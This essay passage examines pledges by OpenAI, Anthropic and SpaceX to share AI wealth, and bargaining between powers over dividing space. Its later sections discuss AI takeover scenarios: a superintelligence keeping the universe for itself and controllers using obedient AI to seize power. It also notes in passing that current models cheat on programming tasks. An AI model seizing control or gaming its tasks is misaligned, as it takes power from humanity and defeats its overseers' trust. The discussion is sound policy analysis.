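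Whether the public gained from the change depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors put in a total of *I*, their returns are all capped at 100 times their investment, and the company eventually pays out *V*. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets *V* − 100*I*, or nothing if that is negative. Under the new arrangement, its stake gives it 0.26*V*. The stake gives the nonprofit more until *V* reaches 100*I*/0.74, or about 135 times the investment, and the cap gives it more above that. The table assumes an investment of $10 billion and leaves out the extra shares.

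| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | None | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $500 trillion | $499 trillion | $130 trillion |

The stake is worth more than the cap unless OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. But the cap was by far the better promise for dividing the universe. At $500 trillion, the upper estimate for the price of all the reachable galaxies, investors would have kept 0.2% under the cap, compared with 74% now.

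OpenAI wasn't entirely free to drop it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, although nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time.

In its policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI also proposes that governments create a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and might pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves governments and companies to work out how to finance the fund, so the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

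### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Technology companies often give executives more shares as the company grows, and Anthropic presents the fund as a way to give such shares to the public instead.

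The company has since handed over the first 5%. The fund received 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus. The first milestone for a further gift is a share price of $124.50, the next is $186.75, and each later one is 50% higher than the one before. A milestone counts as reached only if the price closes above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days.

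If the board gave the full 2% in new shares at every milestone, and nobody issued or sold any others, the fund's part of the company after *k* milestones would be

1 − 0.95/1.02ᵏ.

| Rise in share price | Milestones passed | Fund's part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 10-fold | 5 | 14% |
| 100-fold | 11 | 24% |
| 333-fold | 14 | 28% |

In the last row, Anthropic would be worth about $500 trillion, and its other owners would still hold 72% of it. Even on the most generous assumptions, the scheme grows far too slowly to act as a cap. It does avoid one weakness of the Windfall Clause, because a company can't keep its share price down by reinvesting its profits. However, the board can simply decline to make the extra gifts.

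Anthropic estimates that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good once it counts other promises, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, far more than the tenth in Alexander's joke about moons. The company also matches shares that employees pledge to donate, and about half of employees take part.

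These promises differ in how firm they are. The prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders could change the timing, amount or recipient. The matching programme is already an expense, with $2.1 billion charged to the accounts in the first nine months of 2026. The fund's own shares are the firmest part of the 20%, but they have so far been transferred only to a subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owns.

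For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away. 日本時事新聞 reports that four managers will take over once the board approves separate rules for the fund. They are chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. Shah also runs a charity that helps poorer countries get medicines, which is some reason to hope that money will reach people outside the United States.

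The trust is a weak check on the founders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that existing trustees appoint new ones and that trustees can serve unlimited terms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The fund's intended beneficiaries have no part in any of these decisions.

That could change if the fund gave away shares rather than cash. The fund's shares carry no votes, but such shares generally become voting shares when they pass to an outsider, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company says it might make "direct distributions to specific populations". If it distributed shares, millions of people could get a vote, though the founders would still control 50.1% of the votes.

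Anthropic set the fund up as an ordinary limited company instead of a registered charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But this structure probably gives attorneys general less power over the fund than they had over OpenAI's nonprofit, and they were the only outsiders who could bargain over the cap.

### Two SpaceX shares for every American child

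In October 2026 Elon Musk promised to give every child in the United States one share in SpaceX, the rocket company he runs. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, valued the gift at about $10.8 billion, roughly 1% of Musk's holding. The gift doubled five weeks later, when SpaceX (2026) announced that it would issue one new share for every active Trump Account, a savings account the US government created for children, and that Musk would match it.

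Nearly 70 million of these accounts exist. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, calculates that two shares in each would be worth almost $18 billion in total, or about $255 per child. Parents have to claim an account before they can manage it, and SpaceX hasn't said whether unclaimed accounts qualify. The company plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk will transfer his in June 2027, when he is first allowed to.

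SpaceX's half costs the company no cash, but it dilutes existing owners by about 0.5%. Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX, so he bears nearly half of that dilution and the other shareholders bear the rest. He also bears the whole cost of his own gift.

SpaceX will have about 13.65 billion shares, so if it acquired all 20 billion reachable galaxies and divided them among its shareholders, each share would bring about 1.5 galaxies. A child with two shares would get 2.9, more than the 2.4 each person would get if the galaxies were divided equally among everyone on Earth, because SpaceX will have fewer than two shares for every person alive.

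But the gift goes to less than 1% of the world's population. Together, the children would get about 200 million galaxies, while Musk would get nearly 9 billion. The children would also have very little influence over whether SpaceX handed out any galaxies. The company's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk controls about 82% of the votes. The children, with two ordinary shares each, would together have about 0.2%.

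The children's stake may grow, because Musk says he will donate another share to every child each year. At 70 million shares a year, his holding would last about 87 years. If he did this for a decade and no recipients sold, they would own about 6% of SpaceX but have about 1.5% of the votes. Neither Musk nor the company has explained how the yearly gifts would work.

Families generally can't sell the donated shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar waiting period for lottery tickets. The wait for shares may be too short, because a teenager who sells two shares at 18 to pay for textbooks would give up any claim to 2.9 galaxies, probably before anyone knew whether the claim was worth anything.

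### A pledge without an amount

*The AI Pledge for Humanity* is a promise by individuals, not companies. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including the economist Vernon Smith, the politician Andrew Yang and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They promise to campaign for a universal basic income and to invest "meaningfully" in programmes that give people cash without conditions, using some of any money they earn by working on AI or owning part of it.

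The pledge has the broadest justification of any of these promises. It argues that AI was trained on what everyone wrote, drew and recorded, and depends on publicly funded research, so its gains are a common inheritance and sharing them isn't charity. This resembles the case for counting the public as an essential contributor in the Shapley calculation. On this argument, a farmer in Kenya has as good a claim as an engineer in California, because AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity.

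The commitment itself is much vaguer. It has no minimum, deadline or trigger, and each signatory decides what counts as meaningful. If a thousand signatories gave an average of $1 million, the total would be about 12 cents per person on Earth. The pledge is better understood as a campaign for governments to act, and its value depends on whether they do.

### From charity to control of capital

These promises are hard to compare by dollar value alone, because $255 in shares gives a person something different from $255 in cash. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that produce income.

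Philanthropy gives the public no control over AI companies. A universal basic income gives a little, because citizens can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives more, because it makes the state a shareholder that can vote on company decisions and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves. Trammell and Ho go furthest and imagine that each person also gets a "kill switch", a device that can shut down some valuable piece of equipment. Bostrom would give governments a similar switch over an AI company's data centres.

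| Promise or proposal | What people would get | Who decides | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap, 2019 to 2025 | Grants from profits above the limit | The nonprofit's board | Philanthropy |
| OpenAI Foundation | Grants from a 26% stake | The Foundation's board | Philanthropy |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Possibly a payment from the fund's returns | A government | Sovereign wealth fund |
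| Anthropic's fund | Grants, or possibly direct payments | Anthropic's board, later four managers | Philanthropy |
| SpaceX gift | Two shares per child, locked at first | The child's family, after the lock ends | Basic capital for one country's children |
| AI Pledge for Humanity | Cash from pilot programmes | Each signatory | Philanthropy, with basic income as the goal |

Control matters because people may lose their bargaining power. During the industrial age, workers could strike, and employers needed them to be healthy and educated. If robots did all the work, a strike would achieve nothing, and people living on a basic income would depend on the state to keep paying it and on companies to keep obeying the state. A kill switch would restore something like a strike, because people could turn off the machines instead of withdrawing their labour.

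Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour employers don't value much, and this support need not end. Taxpayers also have a reason to keep paying into the system, since anyone who cheats faces a legal system funded by everyone else.

Philanthropy could be stable for a similar reason. If robot owners cooperated only with other owners who gave to the public each year, each would have to keep giving. But a shock or a private renegotiation among the rich could end the arrangement, and the public would have no way to restore it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy, but most of the large promises made so far are philanthropic.

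Trammell and Ho list three reasons why a state might give people capital instead of giving them cash and letting them decide whether to buy shares. People may save too little, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small owners. The third reason is the most relevant to space. Concentrated ownership can harm everyone else, so each person who keeps a share helps protect the others, but someone who spends all their cash has no reason to consider that benefit.

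A kill switch would work at a launch site but would soon be nearly useless on a departing probe. If a probe left at 99% of the speed of light and its owners sent a stop signal a year later, the signal would take 99 years to catch up. By then, other probes could be on their way too.

### What a person outside America would get

Nobody outside the United States can claim a definite sum under any of these promises. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund may spend money anywhere, but neither owes anything to a particular person. SpaceX's gift excludes foreigners, and a public wealth fund on OpenAI's model would presumably pay the citizens of the country that set it up.

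The table shows how much each person would get if the holders of each stake divided it equally among 8.2 billion people, which none of them has promised to do. The last column covers the case where the company took every reachable galaxy and divided them in proportion to its shares.

| Stake | Value per person | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 26% | $16 | 0.63 |
| Anthropic's fund, 847 million shares | $9 | 0.11 |
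| SpaceX gift, for a child in the United States | $255 | 2.9 |
| SpaceX gift, for anyone else | Nothing | Nothing |

As with the Windfall Clause, expert spending might do more good than an equal split when the gift is money. If the Foundation's $25 billion helped to cure a common disease, a patient in Nigeria could gain far more than the $3 they would get from an equal split. But if the gift were galaxies, an equal split would give each person 0.63 of one, which they could use to join a pool or a value community. If the Foundation held the galaxies instead, they could only hope that its directors shared their ideals.

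None of these promises gives anyone a claim to resources in space. SpaceX comes closest, because it links the gift to its aim to "make life multiplanetary", but it is still offering only a share in a company. The people who control SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic could put the probes in a new company with different owners, and the donated shares might then bring their holders nothing.

### First steps, or gifts that leave donors in charge

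Supporters can reasonably see these gifts as the beginning of broad ownership. The assets are already large, at $130 billion for OpenAI's Foundation and $70 billion for Anthropic's fund. Musk has said that giving shares "directly to the people is the way", and CBS News' *Elon Musk says he plans to gift a SpaceX share* quotes him describing the October gift as the first of many. A government could give every child a stake in AI through accounts that already exist. Owners can also become more generous over time, as most of Alaska's regional corporations did when they admitted people born after the cutoff.

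A more sceptical reading is that donors are trying to win goodwill when they need it. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk to gift every U.S. child shares in SpaceX* (2026) describes the gift as an attempt to build support for Musk's satellite and AI businesses while the technology sector faces intense public and political scrutiny. Mixed motives wouldn't make the shares worth any less to the children. The more serious problem is that the donors have shared income and value generously but kept nearly all the votes.

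The history of OpenAI's cap supports the sceptics. Under the cap, OpenAI promised to share the most in the case where doing so would have cost investors the most, and it removed the cap well before that case arose. The nonprofit kept a quarter of the company partly because charities have legal supervisors who can object. Anthropic's founders can withdraw their pledges without asking anyone, and its board can let every milestone pass without giving another share.

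The SpaceX gift is smaller and much narrower, but the shares belong to the children once they are in the children's accounts. Musk could stop giving more but would have no ordinary legal way to take back what he had given. A worldwide version that gave two shares to each of the 8.2 billion people on Earth would require SpaceX to issue 16.4 billion new shares, more than it has now. The public would then own just over half of the company but have only about a fifth of the votes, because its shares would carry one vote each while Class B shares carry ten.

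## Which rules those who control AI would accept

A promise to share the galaxies means little if someone else can stop the sharing. In late 2026, a few AI companies, the governments of the United States and China, and the rocket company SpaceX could each block a division or help impose one. AI systems may soon be able to do the same.

### Who could block a division

The companies matter most if one of them reaches superintelligence first. The AI Futures Project expects obedient superintelligences to offer their controllers several ways to proceed, some of which would amount to taking over the world. It guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and carry on anyway, perhaps because they trust themselves with such power more than they trust Xi Jinping or one another. If so, they may care more about stopping a rival than about owning everything, and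 they might accept a division that kept anyone from winning outright.

For now, the American and Chinese governments can overrule the companies. AI needs advanced chips, and according to *Introducing Plan A*, the companies and factories that make them are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Both governments could order these factories to supply only licensed customers. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could also track down 98.5% of existing chips. In June 2026, the news site Semafor reported that the White House had already imposed export limits on Anthropic, and attributed the decision to concern over Chinese access. Few other governments could stop a division of space, though they could refuse to recognise it.

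Settling space also requires getting machines off the Earth. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026), the company has launched more than 80% of the mass sent into orbit in every year since 2023, including over 2,200 tons in 2025. The guests on Forethought's November podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discuss why the American share could reach about 99% once SpaceX's giant Starship rocket is flying.

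The guests also discuss whether the United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking American spacecraft, firing lasers at them from the ground or attacking launch sites. The guests then consider whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but not to use it.

The lead may not last. The August 2026 newsletter *FP Week in Review 46*, from Faster, Please!, lists news reports that two Chinese companies have landed reusable rockets. The lead also belongs to a company, SpaceX, rather than a government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the government's bargaining power shrinks when a market is this concentrated. Musk controls about 82% of SpaceX's votes, so Washington might need his cooperation to enforce a treaty on space. He would lose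 much of this influence once factories in space could build probes from local rock, because those probes would not have to be launched from Earth.

### A bargain between two equal rivals

Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning control of nearly all of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the loser would keep only 2 million. The proportions come from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), where the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets one. Whether the rivals should make a deal depends on how much they value extra galaxies.

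Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, so the value of *g* galaxies is log₁₀ *g*. Winning is worth 10.3 and losing 6.3, so the gamble is worth 8.3 on average. A guaranteed 200 million galaxies, or 1% of the endowment, would also be worth 8.3, so each side should prefer any larger guaranteed share to the gamble. Both should much prefer a guaranteed half, which is 10 billion galaxies, fifty times as many.

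Now suppose that twice as many galaxies are twice as good. The gamble is worth 10 billion galaxies on average (ignoring the loser's 2 million), the same as a guaranteed half. The rivals gain from a deal only if a conflict would use up something they value. If fighting used up 10% of the endowment, the winner would get 18 billion galaxies and the gamble would be worth 9 billion. Each side would then accept any share above 45%, which leaves 2 billion galaxies to bargain over.

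The table shows the smallest share of the endowment that each side would accept as the odds change. Only the last two columns account for the 10% lost in a conflict.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum if value rises slowly | Rival's minimum if value rises slowly | Leader's minimum if value is proportional | Rival's minimum if value is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 45% | 45% |
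| 80% | 16% | 0.06% | 72% | 18% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 81% | 9% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 89% | 0.9% |

A leader would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed 92% if value rises slowly with resources, but only until that chance passed 56% if value is proportional to them.

These figures assume that both sides agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 70% chance of winning, rivals for whom value rises slowly with the number of galaxies would still settle for 6% each, so they could easily agree. Rivals for whom value rises in proportion to the number of galaxies would each demand 63%, so no division could satisfy both.

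It isn't obvious whether rivals would accept a guaranteed share of the universe or gamble on getting more. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that most people would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives. But this may change as people get richer. Forethought expects the very rich to turn to whichever of their wants are hardest to satisfy, and they may then value twice the resources twice as much. A leader who would accept half the galaxies today might therefore refuse them after a few years of enormous growth.

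### What sharing would cost a sole winner

A side that has already won no longer needs a deal to protect it against losing, so it would share only if it gave up little by doing so or if sharing served some purpose of its own.

Take a winner whose wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose that a million galaxies would bring it halfway to complete satisfaction, and that its satisfaction with *g* galaxies is

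*g* / (*g* + 1,000,000).

A winner that kept all 20 billion galaxies would be 99.995% satisfied. If it gave away 90% of them, it would still be 99.95% satisfied, and each of 8.2 billion people would get about 2.2 galaxies.

A winner who wanted as many galaxies as possible would lose 90% of what it cared about if it gave away 90% of them. A winner could want this for unselfish reasons. Someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives, for example, might regard every galaxy given to a less ambitious owner as a disaster for the people who could have lived there. Such a winner would share only with people who planned to use their galaxies in the same way.

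The rivals in Forethought's example fall in between. If a winner of that kind gave away 90%, it would lose a quarter of the value it gained by winning rather than losing. It could bear this loss, but it would probably want something in return.

Even a greedy winner might give a little. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for giving away a tiny fraction of one's resources, and argue that in a very rich world it matters most that the fraction isn't zero. If a winner gave away 0.1% of the galaxies, each person would get about 240 million stars, which is ample for comfort but only a thousandth of an equal share.

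Alexander relies on this kind of generosity in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, where he jokes about the moons that a future oligarch might hand out. He also considers rule by oligarchs unlikely, calling it a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for everyone. The AI Futures Project thinks an extreme concentration of power would follow if the companies did manage to align their AI. A handful of people already hold most of the votes at Anthropic and SpaceX, so rule by oligarchs is probably more likely than Alexander suggests.

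### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) made an early case that rivals with different values can expect to get more by compromising than by fighting for everything. How much more depends on when they compromise.

Suppose that the odds are even today, but that next year's AI models will give one side or the other a 90% chance of winning. If value rises slowly, the two sides together need only 2% of the endowment to do as well as they would by gambling today. They can divide the other 98%, the surplus, however they like. Next year the leader alone will demand 40%, and the surplus will fall to 60%. Waiting therefore shrinks the surplus by 7.6 billion galaxies.

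Forethought proves that delay shrinks the expected surplus from a deal, whatever the starting odds, because the surplus falls more when the odds move towards certainty than it rises when they move equally far towards even. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and news is equally likely to change this to 99% or 61%. The surplus is 84% now but will average only 53% after the news. The weaker side can therefore offer the leader extra galaxies for signing early, and both will still be better off.

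Rivals who value galaxies in proportion to their number have less reason to hurry into an agreement. Whatever the odds of winning, an agreement saves the 10% that a conflict would destroy, so by waiting they lose only the resources they put into the race in the meantime.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts speeding up its own development. Bostrom and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most people and governments would gain from a scheme that worked like insurance by sharing the proceeds.

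Uncertainty about who will win gives the contenders a good reason to share with one another. It gives them much less reason to share with everyone else, since a country like Tuvalu clearly won't win. A treaty between two powers could satisfy both while leaving most of humanity with nothing. People outside the contest would have to rely on the contenders' generosity or need for wider support.

An early deal also risks being a bad one. Forethought worries most that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. One remedy is to make the deal explicitly temporary, as Forethought recommends for new global arrangements. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. But as the end of a temporary deal approached, each side would compete to be stronger when talks resumed.

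A permanent minimum might work better. Suppose the rivals guarantee each other 5% of the galaxies and leave the rest to whoever wins. If value rises slowly, this treaty would give them 79% of the benefit of an even split. The winner would have less reason to break its word because it would give up only 5%. Later generations could still decide what to do with the rest.

### Why dividing by power rewards grabbing it

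The rivals could instead agree to divide the galaxies according to each side's chance of winning. This would avoid a war, but each percentage point would bring a side another 200 million galaxies. Both sides would spend heavily to gain a few points, so the contest could waste as much as a race for first possession. If the shares were equal and fixed in advance, improving its chance of winning would not increase a side's share.

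The same incentive affects individuals. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* cites online talk of escaping "the permanent underclass" as a sign of this.

Power also includes the ability to do harm. In an example from Forethought, one person cares about animals and another doesn't. The second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. A division that followed bargaining power would reward threats like this, and the people who care most about others would be most vulnerable to them.

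A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario sees a related flaw in its AI treaty, which would ban training methods that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. The critic argues that an agreement between equals should limit the use of force, but this one only channels it, and that nations would be reluctant to sign. A treaty on galaxies could avoid this objection if it counted people instead of weighing bargaining power.

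### Keeping the agreement

After the rivals have split the galaxies, one may become strong enough to take the other's half. If value rises slowly with the number of galaxies, doubling its holdings would add only 0.3 to their value, while a failed attack that left it with 2 million galaxies would subtract 3.7. It should therefore attack only if it is more than 92% sure of success. A rival that valued galaxies in proportion to their number would attack if it were more than 56% sure, even if the fighting used up a tenth of the endowment. A defence that stopped one attack in ten would deter the first kind of rival, but it would have to stop nearly half to deter the second.

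Forethought suggests that both sides grow at the same pace, with each able to monitor the other and retaliate against small violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked similarly during the Cold War. It limited defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable, so neither could gain much by striking first. The rivals could also put AI systems in charge of punishing violations, or jointly build a force whose AI commanders followed only the treaty.

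Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. A country might secretly build the technology it needed to break away, and inspectors might not be able to tell what another country's AI enforcer would really do. American dominance in launch would also make it hard for countries to grow at the same pace once they were competing in space. But Parrack and Davidson discuss whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. If it could, neither country would be certain of winning, and both would have more reason to make a deal.

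### Whether AI would respect human property

All of these arrangements assume that AI systems will do what people have agreed. Simon Lermen disputes this in *On owning galaxies*, arguing that property has always depended on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took their gold. To Lermen, a deed is only an entry in a government database, and a superintelligence would be more powerful than any government. He expects the AI to keep the universe and use it for whatever it prefers, rather than hand it to humans who might later replace the AI with another one.

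Several AI systems might respect one another's property, because that would take fewer resources than war. But humans wouldn't be parties to their agreements, and Lermen sees no reason for the AI systems to include them. Lermen also doubts that an AI that cared about humanity would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. In either case, people who sped up AI development in the hope of owning galaxies might not get any.

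Scott Alexander replied that the survival of property is one of many possible outcomes. He agrees that nobody will get anything if AI turns against its makers' intentions. An AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute everything, but he points out that companies aren't trying to build one. They train their models to follow a written specification, which includes serving users, obeying the law and so on. If this continues to work, policymakers will ask superintelligent advisers how to keep the world stable, and the new order will grow out of the present one. Money could survive because nobody has time to replace it.

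Alexander thinks a chief executive would find it hard to change the specification secretly. The executive would have to replace the safety team with loyal but highly competent people, retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government, and have a lead that no other company or country could challenge.

One reader answered that a company as a whole might turn its AI against everyone else's interests, which wouldn't require anyone to deceive their colleagues. Another pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't fully absorbed their specifications. Lermen objected that the specifications, which companies wrote for chatbots, barely address a system capable of taking over. Alexander accepted that no current method is reliable enough, and said he meant only that a future version of this method might be.

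Alexander makes a reasonable case that property could survive, but his argument applies to whatever the specification protects, which need not be present wealth. An AI that followed its instructions could uphold equal shares under a treaty as well as shares in a company. One that acted for the moral good would probably favour equal shares, while one that pursued its own goals would defeat every entitlement rule. Lermen's argument therefore weakens rules based on present wealth more than it weakens equal shares, but it is mainly a reason to make AI reliable before dividing anything.

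Forethought proposes AI guardians that would enforce the rules in space. A colony could launch further probes only if they also carried guardians, so enforcement would extend to each new colony. The guardians could uphold any of the rules, but badly chosen rules might be very hard to change, and a flaw shared by all the guardians could endanger every colony at once.

### How the rules compare

The ratings below assume that nobody has won yet and that AI follows its instructions. "High" is favourable in every column.

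| Rule | Acceptance by those who control AI | Ease of administration | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, open list | Low: newcomers could shrink the controllers' own shares without limit | Low: officials must keep deciding which new minds count as persons | Low: one mind could take over by copying itself, unless copies had to split its share |
| Equal shares, closed list | Medium: contenders might agree while the winner is unknown, but a winner who wanted every galaxy would refuse | Medium: officials make the list once, but copies may dispute who is on it | Medium: copying gains nothing, but people born later will want to reopen the list |
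| First possession | High: the leader gives up nothing, though weaker rivals would object | High: nobody has to count people, though owners may dispute boundaries | Low: rivals have a reason to race and to seize what others can't defend, unless one side dominates |
| Reward for building AI | Medium: companies would gain, but governments might not let them keep so much | Low: nobody can measure who made AI safer or how much sooner it arrived | Low: the excluded majority would want to overturn it, and an AI acting for the moral good might agree |
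| Pledges by AI companies | Medium: signing early is cheap and leaves the company in control | Medium: shares are easy to count, but galaxies may never appear as profit | Low: donors can withdraw many pledges, and courts may be too weak to enforce the rest |
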